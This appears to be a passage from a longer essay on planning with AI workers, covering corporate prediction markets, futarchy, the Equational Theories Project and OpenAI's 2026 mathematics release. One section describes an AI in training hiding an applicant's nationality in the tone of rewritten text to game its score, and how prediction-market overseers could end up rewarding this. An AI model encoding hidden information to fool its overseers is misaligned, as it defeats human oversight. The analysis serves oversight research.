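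### Betting on next month's sales

A firm can price its prospects by running a prediction market among its staff. *Information Aggregation Mechanisms* (Chen and Plott, 2002) describes an early example at Hewlett-Packard. To forecast a month's sales of a product, the organisers divided the possible totals into eight to ten ranges and gave each participant some cash and shares in the ranges. Once the sales figure was known, each share in the correct range paid $1 and the others paid nothing.

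If shares in the range from 201 to 220 units trade at 30 cents, the price implies a probability of about 30% for that range. A salesman who knows that a big client is about to order will buy shares in the higher ranges. His purchases raise the forecast even if he never mentions the client.

Hewlett-Packard ran 12 of these markets between 1996 and 1999. Each ran for a week and was open at lunchtime and outside office hours. The company picked people in marketing and finance who knew different things, and added about five from its research laboratories, who knew little about sales but gave the others someone to trade with. Between 7 and 26 people took part in each market.

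Eight of the markets had an official forecast to compare with, and six of those markets were closer to the actual result. The markets' average error was 19.8%, against 22.0% for the official forecasts. This gain is small and hard to interpret, because the official forecasters apparently used the market's figures more than once and the official number also served as a sales target. In the worst miss, the official forecast for one product was 1,838 units, the market's was about 1,794, and the company sold 1,152. The traders worked for the same firm as the forecasters and had evidently made the same mistake.

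In *Corporate Prediction Markets*, Cowgill and Zitzewitz (2013) studied much larger markets at Google, Ford and Koch Industries, a maker of fuels and materials. The journal version (Cowgill and Zitzewitz, 2015) leaves Koch anonymous. The rewards were modest. Google spent $10,000 a quarter on a raffle in which better traders got more tickets, Ford gave away a few $100 gift certificates, and Koch only publicised the names of the best traders.

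| Company | Markets | Traders | In-house forecast | Market's squared error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hewlett-Packard | 12 | 7–26 in each | Official sales forecast | 16% lower |
| Ford | 149 | 902 | Professional sales forecaster | 26% lower |
| Google | 270 | 1,465 | Ranges set by product managers | 27% lower |
| Koch | 1,345 | 57 | Ranges and thresholds set by experts | 8–9% lower |

*Each comparison covers only some of the company's markets. The Hewlett-Packard figure uses percentage errors.*

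Ford is the hardest test because its forecaster was a professional and the company planned production around the forecasts. The market's squared error was 26% lower than the forecaster's, which makes its typical error about 14% smaller, a useful improvement. But if the market were no better than the forecaster, a gap this large would turn up about one time in ten. The Google and Koch results are statistically much firmer, but they compare the market with people who were only helping to set up the questions and may not have tried very hard.

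These studies compare the market with an expert, not with its own best trader. Chen, Fine and Huberman made that second comparison in *Forecasting Uncertain Events with Small Groups* (2001), using experiments at Hewlett-Packard's laboratories. They measured each participant's attitude to risk, adjusted for it and pooled the predictions with a formula. The formula did far better than both the market and the best participant. So trading may not be essential, and a firm with a few dozen forecasters might do better to poll them and combine their answers.

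Markets can require little labour, however. Koch's employees made about nine trades per market, so if each trade took five minutes (a guess), each forecast took around 45 minutes of labour. Prices also settle quickly. The Google and Koch comparisons used prices from the first day of trading, and at Hewlett-Packard the forecasts showed no trend over the week, which suggests that most of the information arrived early. But nearly all of Koch's markets were about outside events, such as commodity prices and elections, rather than the company's own plans.

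### Optimism about deadlines

Google's markets did worst at predicting whether projects would finish on time. Cowgill and Zitzewitz estimate that, other things being equal, shares in an on-time finish were overpriced by about 24 cents on the dollar. Markets on demand for Google's products showed no clear bias.

*Using Prediction Markets to Track Information Flows* (Cowgill, Wolfers and Zitzewitz, 2008) found that in Google's internal prediction markets, people working on a project, and their friends, tended to bet on its success. They made only about 10% of the trades, and other well-informed employees bet against them, but not enough to remove the bias. Traders' moods also affected prices. When Google's stock rose by 2%, shares in good outcomes rose by 3 to 4 cents for a day or so. Employees who sat within a few feet of one another traded alike, so Google's thousand-plus traders held far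 fewer independent opinions.

The optimism had mostly disappeared by the end of the two-and-a-half-year study. Successful traders bet against it and kept trading, while unsuccessful ones tended to drop out. The market thus selected good forecasters, much as choosing superforecasters does, and both methods need a long series of questions with known answers.

### Why companies closed their markets

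Some companies have closed markets for exposing problems. Cowgill and Zitzewitz know of four companies where senior managers shut down or restricted a market after it forecast trouble for a project, and one of those projects became a well-known debacle.

Managers had some respectable reasons for this. If they already knew about the problem, the market's main effect was to reveal it to everyone else, and staff may work harder on a project they believe in. Knowledge that an important project is failing can also be inside information, which restricts employees' freedom to trade the company's shares. Google avoided markets on advertising revenue for this reason. Less respectably, a manager with a weak project may prefer that nobody measure its chances in advance.

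Other markets faded because nobody acted on them. Google's first market, Prophit, wound down when its founders left and nobody knew what to do with it, according to *Mantic Monday*, a column on forecasting. Employees started a second market, Gleangen, in 2020 and let anyone write the questions, which usually went badly. *The Death and Life of Prediction Markets at Google* (Schwartz, 2024) describes how hard it was to turn Gleangen's forecasts into something decision-makers could use.

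Google's first market changed at least one plan. For six straight quarters, the company had failed to hire a senior executive for an important new project, and the traders had predicted each failure. A senior manager told a company meeting that he was "shocked and outraged by the lack of brown-nosing" and that the failures had led the company to rethink what sort of candidate it wanted. It made the hire that quarter. The managers had to work out the cause and the remedy themselves, since the traders had only predicted the failures.

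### Futarchy, step by step

The economist Robin Hanson proposed futarchy, a system in which officials can't ignore the market because its prices decide policy. His slogan for it is "vote on values, but bet on beliefs". Voters or their representatives decide what they want and how to measure it, and traders bet on which policy will deliver it.

The core of futarchy is a decision market, whose prices estimate how well things will go under each option. A firm that had to choose between Plan A and Plan B could run one like this:

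1. The directors define success, for example that the new product passes its safety tests by June.
2. The firm opens two markets. A share in either pays $1 if the product succeeds, but the A market counts only if the firm adopts Plan A, and the B market only if it adopts Plan B.
3. People trade until a fixed closing time.
4. The firm adopts the plan with the higher price.
5. It cancels every trade in the other market and returns the money.
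6. In June, it pays the holders of shares in the plan it adopted.

Someone who gives Plan A a 70% chance of success will pay 55 cents for an A share. If the firm chooses A, she owns something she values at 70 cents, and if it chooses B, she gets her 55 cents back. She can therefore bet on A without worrying about whether the firm will choose it. Trades on the rejected plan must be cancelled because nobody will ever see how it would have turned out.

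A market that prices plans could direct AI workers without its traders having to agree, explain themselves or meet, and the price can draw on knowledge that no director has. Somebody still has to write the plans, and the measure of success has to include everything the directors care about. If it leaves out cost, the traders will favour an expensive plan with a slightly better chance of success.

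### A correct price and a bad decision

The main flaw in futarchy is that a conditional price can be an accurate forecast and still be bad advice. Suppose only the board has seen a test result, which is equally likely to be good or bad. Plan A succeeds 80% of the time when the result is good and 20% of the time when it is bad, and the board approves the plan only when the result is good.

Trades in Plan A then stand only after a good signal, so the right price for an A share is 80 cents. But the plan would succeed only half the time if the firm approved it regardless of the signal (0.5 × 0.8 + 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.5).

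Now suppose Plan B succeeds 60% of the time whatever the signal. An outsider who sees A priced at 80 cents and B at 60 cents, and so always picks A, will succeed 50% of the time. Always picking B would succeed 60% of the time. The board, which picks A after a good signal and B after a bad one, succeeds 70% of the time. Following the prices is the worst of the three policies, even though no trader has made a mistake.

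If traders know that the firm will follow the price blindly, they won't pay 80 cents, because their trades will also stand after bad signals. An A share is then worth 50 cents, and the firm chooses Plan B. The distortion therefore depends on who the traders think will decide. It is greatest when the market only advises and a better-informed board makes the final decision, which is how most companies would want to use a market. People overseeing AI workers would presumably also want to keep a veto, and a veto based on private information brings back the distortion.

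### Repairs and what they cost

The simplest repair is for the board to publish its signal before trading ends. The price of an A share then moves to 80 cents or 20 cents, and the rule leads to the right choice each time. But publishing the signal may expose a trade secret or a security hole, and traders can't be sure the board has told them everything. Letting board members trade would also get their information into the price, but others may be reluctant to bet against them.

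Another option is to bind the firm to the closing price. This removes the distortion, but it prevents the firm from using anything the board knows and the traders don't. In the example, the firm would always choose Plan B and succeed 60% of the time instead of 70%.

Randomising some decisions lets the board keep its discretion over the rest. The firm might announce that it will settle one decision in ten by tossing a coin, and cancel all the trades in the other nine. Trades then count only when the signal played no part in the decision, so the price of an A share falls to 50 cents. If the firm tossed the coin but let the other trades stand, 95% of the adopted A plans would still have had a good signal, and the price would fall only to 77 cents.

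Randomising directly loses fairly few successes. A coin toss between the plans succeeds 55% of the time and the board succeeds 70% of the time, so using a coin toss for ten out of 100 decisions would lose about 1.5 successes. The weaker incentive for traders is a more serious problem. A bet on Plan A would count only one time in twenty, so a trader who spots a share underpriced by 10 cents can expect to make half a cent from it. The firm would need much larger stakes to attract the same effort. It would also have to carry out whichever plan the coin toss selected, which is unacceptable if one of the plans might be dangerous.

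When trials take little time and money, the firm can avoid cancelling trades by trying every plan on a small scale. AI workers could make this practical for many more decisions. A team that can build five rough versions of a product overnight can open a market on each, test all five, and pay out on every market. People still have to judge the results, and a small trial may reveal little about a plan whose benefits take years to appear.

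### Decision markets in use

Ford ran markets of this kind on possible car features. In 2010, employees traded on whether each of 48 features would attract enough interest from a focus group at a given price. These markets are unusually easy to judge because Ford eventually showed every feature to a focus group, so it cancelled no trades.

The prices were poor estimates of probability. Cowgill and Zitzewitz estimate that a feature trading at 80 cents had about a 77% chance of reaching the target, but one at 60 cents had only about a 43% chance and one at 40 cents about 9%. Features with mixed support among employees seem never to have reached the target. A rule that approved every feature above 50 cents would have approved many that failed, while a rule that approved only the highest-priced features would have done reasonably well. This suggests that a planner should trust how a new decision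 market ranks plans before trusting its prices as probabilities.

The markets might have improved with practice, but the study covers only their first 15 days. Ford then switched to paying traders according to the final market price instead of the focus groups' verdict. Ford no longer had to wait for the focus groups, but traders now had to guess what other traders would think, and they could earn as much from a shared mistake as from being right. In 2011, Ford said that trading in its features market had led it to reject a Ford-branded bike carrier and a vacuum cleaner built into the car. Ford never sold either product, so there is no way to check whether it was right to reject them.

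MetaDAO, a cryptocurrency project that launched in late 2023, is the best-known attempt to run an organisation by futarchy. When someone makes a proposal, such as spending part of the treasury, people trade the project's token in two conditional markets, one for each outcome. After a few days, the proposal passes if the token's average price is sufficiently higher in the "pass" market than in the "fail" market.

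Its decisions are harder to judge than Ford's. If the token falls after a proposal passes, it might have fallen further had the proposal failed, and nobody can observe that alternative. Many similar proposals, some decided at random, would provide much better evidence than a few successes or failures.

Averaging the price over several days makes it harder to swing a vote with a burst of last-minute buying, but it also slows the response to real news. If a plan trades at 80 cents in a three-day market until a discovery six hours before the close sends it to 20 cents, the average still ends at 75 cents.

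Traders might try to manipulate a price that controls a treasury. Cowgill and Zitzewitz review fairly reassuring evidence from ordinary prediction markets. In past episodes of apparent manipulation, other traders took the opposite side and limited the damage. Manipulation did not reduce accuracy in one set of experiments, but in another its effect depended on how the traders' information was related.

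Cancelled trades weaken this defence in a decision market. Suppose Plan A is worth 50 cents and Plan B 60 cents, and a contractor who would profit from Plan A bids its price up to 65 cents. Honest traders can sell to him at that price. But if they sell enough to bring the price below 60 cents, the firm picks Plan B and cancels the A trades, so they profit only if they fail to correct the price. The contractor gets his money back if the attempt fails, and if it succeeds he may earn more from the contract than he loses on the shares. Randomising some decisions would help here too, because honest sellers would then sometimes be paid even when Plan B had the higher price.

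### Traders who notice the trick

Using a market to approve the work of an AI in training could also lead the overseer to reward cheating, even if the prices are accurate and nobody manipulates them. Farquhar and colleagues warn that traders could have this effect when an overseer using MONA delegates approval to a prediction market.

The paper's example is the loan experiment, in which the AI was meant to remove the applicant's nationality from the text before deciding. Suppose traders could buy a contract that pays $1 if the decision is scored as correct. If the AI rewrites the text honestly, the contract should trade at about 70 cents, because only the applicant's finances are left and they predict the correct decision 70% of the time. If the AI hides the nationality in the tone of the text and traders notice, the contract should trade at close to $1, because nationality predicts the correct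 decision perfectly in this data. The overseer sees the high price and gives a high approval, which trains the AI to hide the nationality again.

The overseer paid the traders to predict the score, and they did. A trader might sell the shares and then report the trick, expecting the price to fall, but everyone who has bought them would want it kept secret.

A better market makes this problem worse. In a perfect market, the price would equal the reward the AI could expect to earn from that point on. Myopic training removes this quantity from the AI's objective, and the market would put it back. Less skilled forecasters might miss the hidden code and approve the honest rewrite just as readily. So an overseer who hires better forecasters to raise the planning ceiling also gives up some of the protection that justified accepting the ceiling.

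Replacing the human traders with AI forecasters, which now do about as well as professionals, could cut the time needed to get a price from a day to minutes. But the forecasters might also be quicker than humans to notice a code written by a similar model. Hadfield and Koh (2025), in *An Economy of AI Agents*, raise a related concern about AI agents that shop on people's behalf. The agents' mistakes may not affect prices if each agent is small and the mistakes are independent and average out to zero. If the agents share a bias, prices may stop reflecting what people want. Similarly, if the traders in a prediction market were all copies of one model, the price would in effect reflect one opinion, however many traders there were.

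The overseer could pay traders for predicting something other than the AI's score. For instance, reviewers might examine a random 5% of steps in depth, without waiting to see how the AI's plan turned out. The market would pay trades on those steps according to the reviewers' verdict and cancel the rest. A trader who spotted the hidden nationality would then have a reason to sell and to show the reviewers where to look. But reviewers' time is expensive, and with 95% of trades cancelled, the stakes would again have to be large. Traders would also still put a high price on any trick they expected the reviewers to miss, even after a hint.

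## Mathematicians directing automated provers

A market in approvals fails if traders notice a trick and keep quiet about it. This is less of a risk for mathematicians, because a computer can check each step of a proof written in a formal language such as Lean. The result doesn't depend on whether a professor, an anonymous student or a program wrote the proof.

Mathematics is the closest existing case of a scientific community planning work for machines. Terence Tao, a Fields Medalist, started the Equational Theories Project in September 2024 partly to find out how such a collaboration should work. *The Equational Theories Project* (Bolan, Breitner and colleagues, 2025) describes the project's mathematics and how it was managed.

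### Twenty-two million questions

The project studied magmas. A magma is a set with an operation, written ◇, that combines any two of its elements into one. An equational law is an equation that holds for every choice of elements, such as the commutative law, x ◇ y = y ◇ x, or the associative law, x ◇ (y ◇ z) = (x ◇ y) ◇ z. There are 4,694 laws that use the operation at most four times. For every ordered pair of different laws, the project asked whether a magma that obeys the first must also obey the second. That makes 4,694 × 4,693 = 22,028,942 possible implications.

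Rock-paper-scissors, for example, shows that the commutative law doesn't imply the associative law. Let x ◇ y be the winning throw when x is played against y. The order of the throws doesn't matter, so the operation is commutative. But it isn't associative, because (rock ◇ paper) ◇ scissors is scissors, while rock ◇ (paper ◇ scissors) is rock.

One small example can refute many implications, because a computer can test it against every law on the list. A magma that obeys 100 of the laws and breaks the other 4,594 refutes 100 × 4,594 = 459,400 implications. The project's computers checked all of the roughly 4.3 billion magmas with two to four elements, and 524 of these were enough to refute 13.6 million of the 13.9 million false implications. The search took 165 processor-hours, about a week on one processor.

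Most of the true implications also followed from others. If law A implies law B and B implies C, then A implies C. Reversing the order of the operation in both laws of a true implication gives another true implication. These two rules reduced 8.2 million true implications to 10,657 that needed a direct proof. Automated theorem provers, which search for a chain of logical steps from one statement to another, could prove all of these.

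People therefore usually picked a method, such as trying every operation of the form x ◇ y = ax + by, and had the machine apply it to every question still open, rather than giving it one question at a time. A planner who works this way can keep many workers busy with few decisions.

### Who chose the next target

Tao picked the overall goal because it suited a crowd and computers and had some mathematical interest. The idea came from a 2023 question on MathOverflow, a public forum for mathematicians. He left much of the organisation open. When he first wrote to Lean users, in *Proposing a universal algebra exploration using Lean* (Tao, 2024), he had proofs about only 11 test laws and asked for ideas on how to set up the rest.

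More than fifty people contributed. The organisers posted tasks on a public board, often after someone raised an idea in the project's chat forum. A contributor claimed a task by commenting on it, and software prevented anyone else from claiming it. The contributor then submitted a proof, other software checked it, and an organiser reviewed it before adding it to the shared collection. In an earlier project, Tao had kept the list of tasks and claims by hand, which took a lot of his time.

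Bolan and colleagues report that many contributors started their own investigations without central approval, which caused few problems because hardly any part of the work depended on another. A public dashboard, updated automatically from the checked proofs, showed how many implications were resolved, conjectured or unknown. On another page, anyone could enter a magma and immediately see whether it settled an open question. Like Irina Krush's analysis tree, these tools showed people where the gaps were, but no one person had to keep them up to date.

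Tao set the goal, the organisers turned suggestions into tasks, and individuals chose problems they thought their own methods could solve. This worked because everyone could see whether the number of unknown implications had fallen, a measure of progress that few research programmes have.

### Contributions from strangers

The Polymath projects, an earlier experiment in open collaboration, had no such checking. Tim Gowers, another Fields medallist, started the first in 2009 by posting a problem on his blog and inviting anyone to help. By Michael Nielsen's count, 27 people wrote about 800 comments in 37 days, by which time they had essentially found a proof. But somebody had to read, judge and combine the comments, which is feasible for 800 comments but not for 22 million implications. In a later post, *Mathematics Distillation Challenge*, Tao presents the equational project as a successor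 to Polymath that added Lean and automated provers.

Lean can replace much of the reading because a small program called the kernel checks every proof and accepts a step only if it follows from what came before. This mattered because many of the project's informal proofs contained serious errors. The organisers also ran two independent checkers, in case a contributor or an AI tool found a way to get a false proof past Lean.

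However, the kernel checks only whether a proof establishes a statement, not whether the statement is the one people meant. If somebody defines a law wrongly, a flawless proof about it is useless. Lean also could not have stopped a bug in another script from listing thousands of bogus conjectures for volunteers to work on. People had to check the definitions, the scripts and the software that ran the checks.

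The organisers still had plenty to do. Bolan and colleagues compare their role to that of the lead scientist on a large experiment, who spends most of the time managing other people's work. At the start there were too few organisers, and reviews suffered. Contributors built their own theory of one kind of magma before anyone noticed that Lean's standard library already had it. Machine checking meant that nobody had to decide whom to believe, but other coordination problems remained.

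The project to write a proof of Fermat's Last Theorem in Lean nonetheless adopted the same system of tasks and claims.

### Three weeks for the bulk, six months for the rest

By 16 October 2024, 20 days after Tao's message, only 362 implications, about one in 60,000, were still unknown. The project finished on 14 April 2025, so nine-tenths of the time went to the last few hundred cases and to writing everything up in Lean.

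Perhaps two dozen false implications each needed its own delicate construction. The hardest task was showing that law 1729 doesn't imply law 817, which took several months and more than 4,000 lines of Lean written by several people. The project had also added a second goal, to settle the same implications for finite magmas only, but nobody could settle one of these implications and its mirror image.

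| Who or what | Main contribution |
|---|---|
| Brute-force search | Refuted 13.6 million implications with 524 small magmas |
| Automated provers | Proved the true implications and found some counterexamples |
| Language models | Wrote interface code, completed lines of Lean and once guessed a useful set of rewriting rules |
| People | Chose the methods, invented constructions for the hardest cases and reviewed the results |

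*Division of labour in the Equational Theories Project.*

In the hard cases, language models suggested nothing useful that the participants couldn't have proposed themselves. This finding is out of date because it concerns models from 2024 and early 2025.

A small neural network trained on 60% of the implications predicted the rest with 99.7% accuracy, and training on only 1% still gave 99.3%. A prover could use such predictions to choose whether to look for a proof or a counterexample, which would save a lot of computing on a larger set of laws. But an error rate of 0.3% across 22 million implications would mean 66,000 mistakes, about 180 times the number of cases that were hard in October 2024, and a planner would not know which predictions were wrong.

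The community almost certainly did better than its best member could have done alone, because no single method covered everything and the hardest proof combined several people's ideas. It is less clear whether it did better than one person would have done in the same total time. If fifty contributors averaged two hours a week (a guess), they spent about 2,900 hours, or a year and a half of full-time work for one mathematician. One able person with the same provers could probably have done the easy proofs, which were most of the total, in a few weeks. The community was most useful for the few hard proofs, where it helped to have many people with different tricks.

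### Problem lists as plans

Most mathematics has no dashboard, but lists of open problems serve as a loose plan. David Hilbert published 23 problems after a lecture in 1900, and mathematicians worked on them for the rest of the century. *The Mathematicians are struggling* (Gans, 2026) similarly describes the Millennium Prize problems as seven questions that mathematicians thought deserved more attention and backed with a million dollars each.

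Paul Erdős, a Hungarian mathematician who died in 1996, spent decades posing problems in papers, lectures and letters, sometimes with a cash prize. Thomas Bloom, a British mathematician, later gathered them on the Erdős Problems website. The archive has more than 1,000 conjectures and has become a test for AI, according to Slashdot's *AI Models Are Starting To Crack High-Level Math Problems*.

A list like this is limited by what its maintainer knows. In October 2025 an OpenAI executive announced that GPT-5 had solved ten Erdős problems, but it had found the solutions in existing papers. Bloom explained that "open" on his site meant only that he didn't know of a solution. The list also reflects Erdős's taste for questions that are short to state, mostly about whole numbers and combinations, and nobody voted on whether these were the best problems to give automated provers.

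Other lists do involve a committee. Epoch AI's *About FrontierMath* describes a set of unsolved problems that the research group compiled to test AI systems. Mathematicians, especially an editorial board, sorted the problems by significance.

The largest known use of such problems came on 6 October 2026, when OpenAI released 722 manuscripts on 372 open problems. TechSpot's *OpenAI publishes 722 AI-generated math papers as researchers challenge its closed model* reported that the company had given an unreleased model about 4,000 problems. Mathematicians had left the 372 problems open, but OpenAI decided what to give the model. How it drew up the list of 4,000 is hard to reconstruct. The company consulted an advisory group of mathematicians at the Institute for Advanced Study, but OpenAI's *Sharing AI progress in mathematics* describes their advice as being about how to release the results.

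In *On mass-produced math*, Leech, Fraser and Grietzer (2026) went through the results in the first few days. OpenAI counted 63% of the 372 problems as fully solved and another 27% as solved in special cases. There were complete Lean proofs for 42%. OpenAI had already withdrawn three proofs and repaired 14, which is fairly normal for new mathematics.

The model thus fully solved about 6% of the problems it was given. Marcus (2026), in *Brief remark on OpenAI’s giant math drop*, complained that OpenAI had disclosed too little about its procedure and failure rate. Nobody outside the company can see which 3,600 or so problems produced nothing, and knowing this would be valuable to a planner.

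The low success rate hardly mattered, because attempts were cheap. Leech and colleagues estimate, very roughly, that each result used $100 to $1,000 of computing. If failed attempts cost the same, all 4,000 attempts cost between $400,000 and $4 million, or about $1,700 to $17,000 for each problem fully solved. OpenAI could therefore try all 4,000 problems, whereas a grant panel would have had to rank them and fund a few.

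### Who planned the proofs?

We could read the release as a success for human planning. On this view, generations of mathematicians set the agenda by deciding which questions were deep, which were connected and which were not worth pursuing, and the model supplied the answers. It also learned its methods from their papers. The planning took a century or more, but it was finished before the machines were built, so its slowness didn't delay their work.

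The other reading is that human planning ended at the problem statement. Dent (2026) reports in *OpenAI just posted hundreds more results on major math problems* that most of the results came from one prompt to one AI agent. Nobody gave the agent a list of lemmas or approved its strategy halfway through. The model did the extensive planning needed to get from the statement of a famous problem to a long proof.

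One of the new proofs, on a variant of Hilbert's tenth problem, illustrates this. The original problem asks for an algorithm that can tell whether any given polynomial equation has a solution in whole numbers. Mathematicians have known since 1970 that no such algorithm exists, but the same question about solutions in fractions stayed open because, as Leech and colleagues explain, nobody could find a suitable formula to pick out the whole numbers from among the fractions. The model's 62-page proof doesn't need such a formula, and it uses two other new results from the same release. A human planner would very likely have made finding the formula the first subgoal, and even a thousand workers following that plan might still be looking for it.

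Another paper proved that the Riemann zeta function, which governs how the prime numbers are spaced, has no zeros with real part above 7/8. Frank Calegari, a number theorist, called this an intermediate result that "no one ever imagined would be proved without also getting RH", the Riemann hypothesis. So people would probably not have chosen it as a step toward the hypothesis. This example is weaker evidence for independent planning, because OpenAI says the result didn't come from its standard procedure and staff may have guided it more closely.

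The second reading seems more accurate for the proofs, and the first for the choice of problems. But people may not keep control of that choice either. Leech and colleagues report that the release solved 90 of the "top 500" open problems in mathematics, a ranking that AI systems had produced.

A few months earlier, Tao had expected people to do the creative parts of large mathematical projects and AI to do most of the technical work. Willison (2026) quotes a June article in IEEE Spectrum on this idea of "big mathematics". The Equational Theories Project divided the work roughly this way. In the October release, however, the model did much of the creative work that Tao had expected people to do.

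Allowing this was reasonable in mathematics, because Lean can check a baffling proof as easily as an obvious one. The limit on planning then depends on which problems people can state, and hardly at all on which strategies they can follow. An overseer using MONA might well have rejected the route that avoided the formula. But nothing like Lean can check a drug programme or an economic policy, so a baffling plan is much harder to trust in those fields.

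### Whether solving the problems was the point

A list of problems works as a plan only if solving them gives the community what it wants. In *A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics* (2026), Tao and 24 other Fields medallists argued that solutions no longer do this. Howlett noted in *25 winners of math's 'Nobel Prize' decry the AI invasion* that the declaration appeared on 11 September, a week after AI solved one of the field's biggest open problems.

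The medallists accept that AI can now solve major problems, but they object that solving problems is "only a tool and proxy" for understanding. Solving a famous problem used to be a good measure of progress because it required new ideas, which other mathematicians then discussed, simplified and eventually put into textbooks. Students learned to do research by struggling with smaller problems. If companies rush to mass-produce answers, nobody will have worked through the ideas behind them, and earlier work will often not get proper credit. Although nobody has cheated, this is close to reward hacking, because problems get solved without the understanding that solving them used to indicate.

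Gowers agreed with much of the letter but did not sign it. In *Why I didn’t sign the Fields medallists’ letter* (Gowers, 2026), he recalls trying to prove Fermat's Last Theorem at about the age of 11. He failed, but he noticed that if you take the differences between successive cubes, then the differences between those, and so on, you soon reach a row of sixes. When a teacher covered the topic years later, he understood it better for having found it himself. He therefore accepts that people learn from working on a problem whether or not they solve it, but he objects to the claim that understanding is *the* goal. Some mathematicians solve problems in order to understand, while others seek understanding in order to solve problems, and he doesn't think either temperament is wrong.

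Timothy Nguyen, a mathematician at Google DeepMind, was less sympathetic. He replied in Proofs and Prompts' *Two responses to “A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics”* (2026) that what counts as understanding has always changed. The proof of the classification of finite simple groups already runs to thousands of pages, more than any one person can fully absorb. Interpreting an AI's proof may also take a community of mathematicians, and he doesn't see that as necessarily a defect.

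After the October release, the Association for Human Mathematics objected that mathematicians "did not ask for this work to be done". In *The Mathocalypse*, Aaronson (2026) compared this objection to G. H. Hardy asking Ramanujan who had told him to prove all those strange identities. The objection is also odd because putting a problem on a public list looks very much like asking for it to be solved. But Aaronson also thinks mathematicians who understood the ideas in all 372 results could do many new things with them, which he counts as a reason to keep human understanding central.

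These replies show that people can still study a proof after a machine has found it, but not that they will learn as much from reading it as they would have from looking for it. Gowers' own story suggests they may not. This matters for planning as well as for mathematicians' careers because, as the medallists point out, years of training also taught people to ask new questions. If human planners mainly contribute questions, and they learned to ask good ones by trying to answer old ones, then delegating all the answers could slowly make people worse at planning.

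### Spreading effort and herding

A list of problems doesn't determine how many people should try each approach. Philosophers of science have studied whether a community can divide people well among approaches without a director. Philip Kitcher argued in *The Division of Cognitive Labor* (1990) that it can, and that a desire for credit helps.

Suppose ten mathematicians want to prove a theorem. Approach A has a 60% chance of being workable and approach B a 30% chance, independently of each other. If an approach is workable, each person on it has a 50% chance of finding the proof. With n people, the chance that approach A succeeds is then

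0.6 × (1 − 0.5ⁿ)

and the formula for B has 0.3 in place of 0.6.

If all ten people care only about working on the approach most likely to succeed, they all choose A and succeed 60% of the time, though the tenth person adds almost nothing. Putting six on A and four on B raises the chance that at least one approach succeeds to 70.6%.

Now suppose they want credit, and the people on a successful approach share it equally. With all ten on A, each person's expected share is about 0.06. Someone who moves to B alone has an expected share of 0.15, so she moves. Others follow until seven are on A and three are on B, when nobody gains by switching. Nobody planned this split, but with it the community succeeds 70.2% of the time, nearly as often as with the best possible split.

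| How the ten choose | On A | On B | Chance of a proof |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone backs the favourite | 10 | 0 | 59.9% |
| Everyone seeks credit | 7 | 3 | 70.2% |
| A director who knows the odds | 6 | 4 | 70.6% |

A well-informed director still does slightly better than the community, but directors are often badly informed. A director who mistakenly thinks B is hopeless will put everyone on A, whereas ten people with different hunches are unlikely to all make the same mistake.

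Science usually gives most of the credit to whoever makes a discovery first. Michael Strevens, in *The Role of the Priority Rule in Science* (2003), defends this rule on the grounds that a second discovery of the same thing is worth little to society. Rewarding only the first discovery draws more people to the most promising approach than rewarding every success would. But the rule works only if people know roughly how crowded each approach is, and it fails if they all misjudge the odds in the same way. The Equational Theories Project's public list of claims helped people see how crowded each approach was, but it could not have corrected a shared misjudgment of the odds.

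Communication can also cause herding. Kevin Zollman's *The Communication Structure of Epistemic Communities* (2007) simulates scientists choosing between an established method and a new one that is slightly better. Each scientist uses whichever method looks better and shares the results with certain colleagues. When every scientist sees all the results, a few unlucky ones can persuade the whole community to drop the new method, and then nobody collects the evidence that would correct the mistake. When each scientist hears from only a couple of others, misleading results spread slowly, and somebody usually sticks with the new method long enough to show that it works. Communities with fewer connections are right more often but take longer to agree.

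Sarita Rosenstock, Justin Bruner and Cailin O'Connor (2017) varied Zollman's assumptions in *In Epistemic Networks, Is Less Really More?* and found that limiting communication helps mainly when the problem is hard, with few scientists, little data and a small difference between the methods. Proofs are also less vulnerable than experiments to a run of misleading results, since a correct proof stays correct. Mathematicians can still follow one another in judging which routes are worth trying, as they may have done with the formula for Hilbert's tenth problem.

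AI workers aren't motivated by credit, so they have no incentive to try different approaches. Ten copies of one model will probably all choose approach A, even if they never communicate, because they have the same training. Their planner can fix this by assigning four of them to B. With enough workers, the exact split stops mattering. A thousand workers divided evenly between the two approaches would succeed 72% of the time, and adding more workers wouldn't raise that figure. If someone thought of a third approach with only a 20% chance of being workable, adding it would raise the figure to about 78%.

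## Problems solved in short shifts by people who never see the whole

The volunteers in the Equational Theories Project could divide their work easily because the goal came in 22 million separate pieces. With most plans, somebody first has to decide what the pieces are, and that person usually has to understand the whole problem. If people could divide that job too, so that nobody had to understand more than they could learn in a few minutes, a planning body could grow almost without limit. It might then make plans far more complex than any one member could follow.

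Researchers call this idea factored cognition. They have tried it on people, with fairly poor results, and more recently on language models.

### Consulting copies of yourself

In January 2016 Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, imagined a man called Hugh who can ask a machine questions. The machine answers each question exactly as Hugh would if he had the machine too. In effect, Hugh consults copies of himself, who can consult further copies, and so on. Christiano called this arrangement HCH, for "Humans Consulting HCH".

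Suppose a town asks Hugh whether to repair its old bridge or replace it, and each copy of Hugh has 15 minutes. The tree of questions might look like this:

- Should the town repair the bridge or replace it?
  - What would a repair cost per year of use?
    - How much would the work cost? ($4 million)
    - How long would it last? (10 years)
  - What would a new bridge cost per year of use?
    - How much would it cost to build? ($15 million)
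    - How long would it last? (60 years)

The two copies in the middle report $400,000 and $250,000 a year, so Hugh recommends a new bridge. He never learns how anyone arrived at the figures, and the copies at the bottom don't know that the town has a choice to make.

A bigger tree can do far more work in only a little more time. If every copy above the bottom level asks three questions, and there are five levels below Hugh, 364 copies do up to 91 hours of thinking between them. Copies on the same level work at the same time, so Hugh still gets his answer within 90 minutes.

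Nobody can copy Hugh, but Christiano wanted to use HCH as a pattern for training AI. A developer would train a model to imitate what a person does in a short time, give people copies of the model as assistants, and then train the next model to imitate a person working with those assistants. Short shifts suit this method because a developer can record thousands of people working for ten minutes, but not for ten years. Each copy also only has to answer the question it is given, much like a short-horizon AI worker.

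Christiano also defined a version in which a market supplies the answers by predicting what Hugh would say after consulting the market. He was unsure whether any version would be as capable as the AI or the traders behind it, but guessed that the market version would not be.

Eliezer Yudkowsky, who co-founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, doubted that short shifts could add up to deep understanding. His example was Hessian-free optimization, a way of training neural networks that is hard to grasp without calculus. A bright person who knows only arithmetic might learn algebra in a day. Yudkowsky couldn't see how any number of such people, with one day each, would invent a technique that none of them had time to understand. They could follow instructions blindly, but then their good intentions would no longer protect anyone from a bad result. Christiano thought he and Yudkowsky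 disagreed about how far people can divide thinking, and proposed to settle the question by experiment.

### Ten minutes on a programming puzzle

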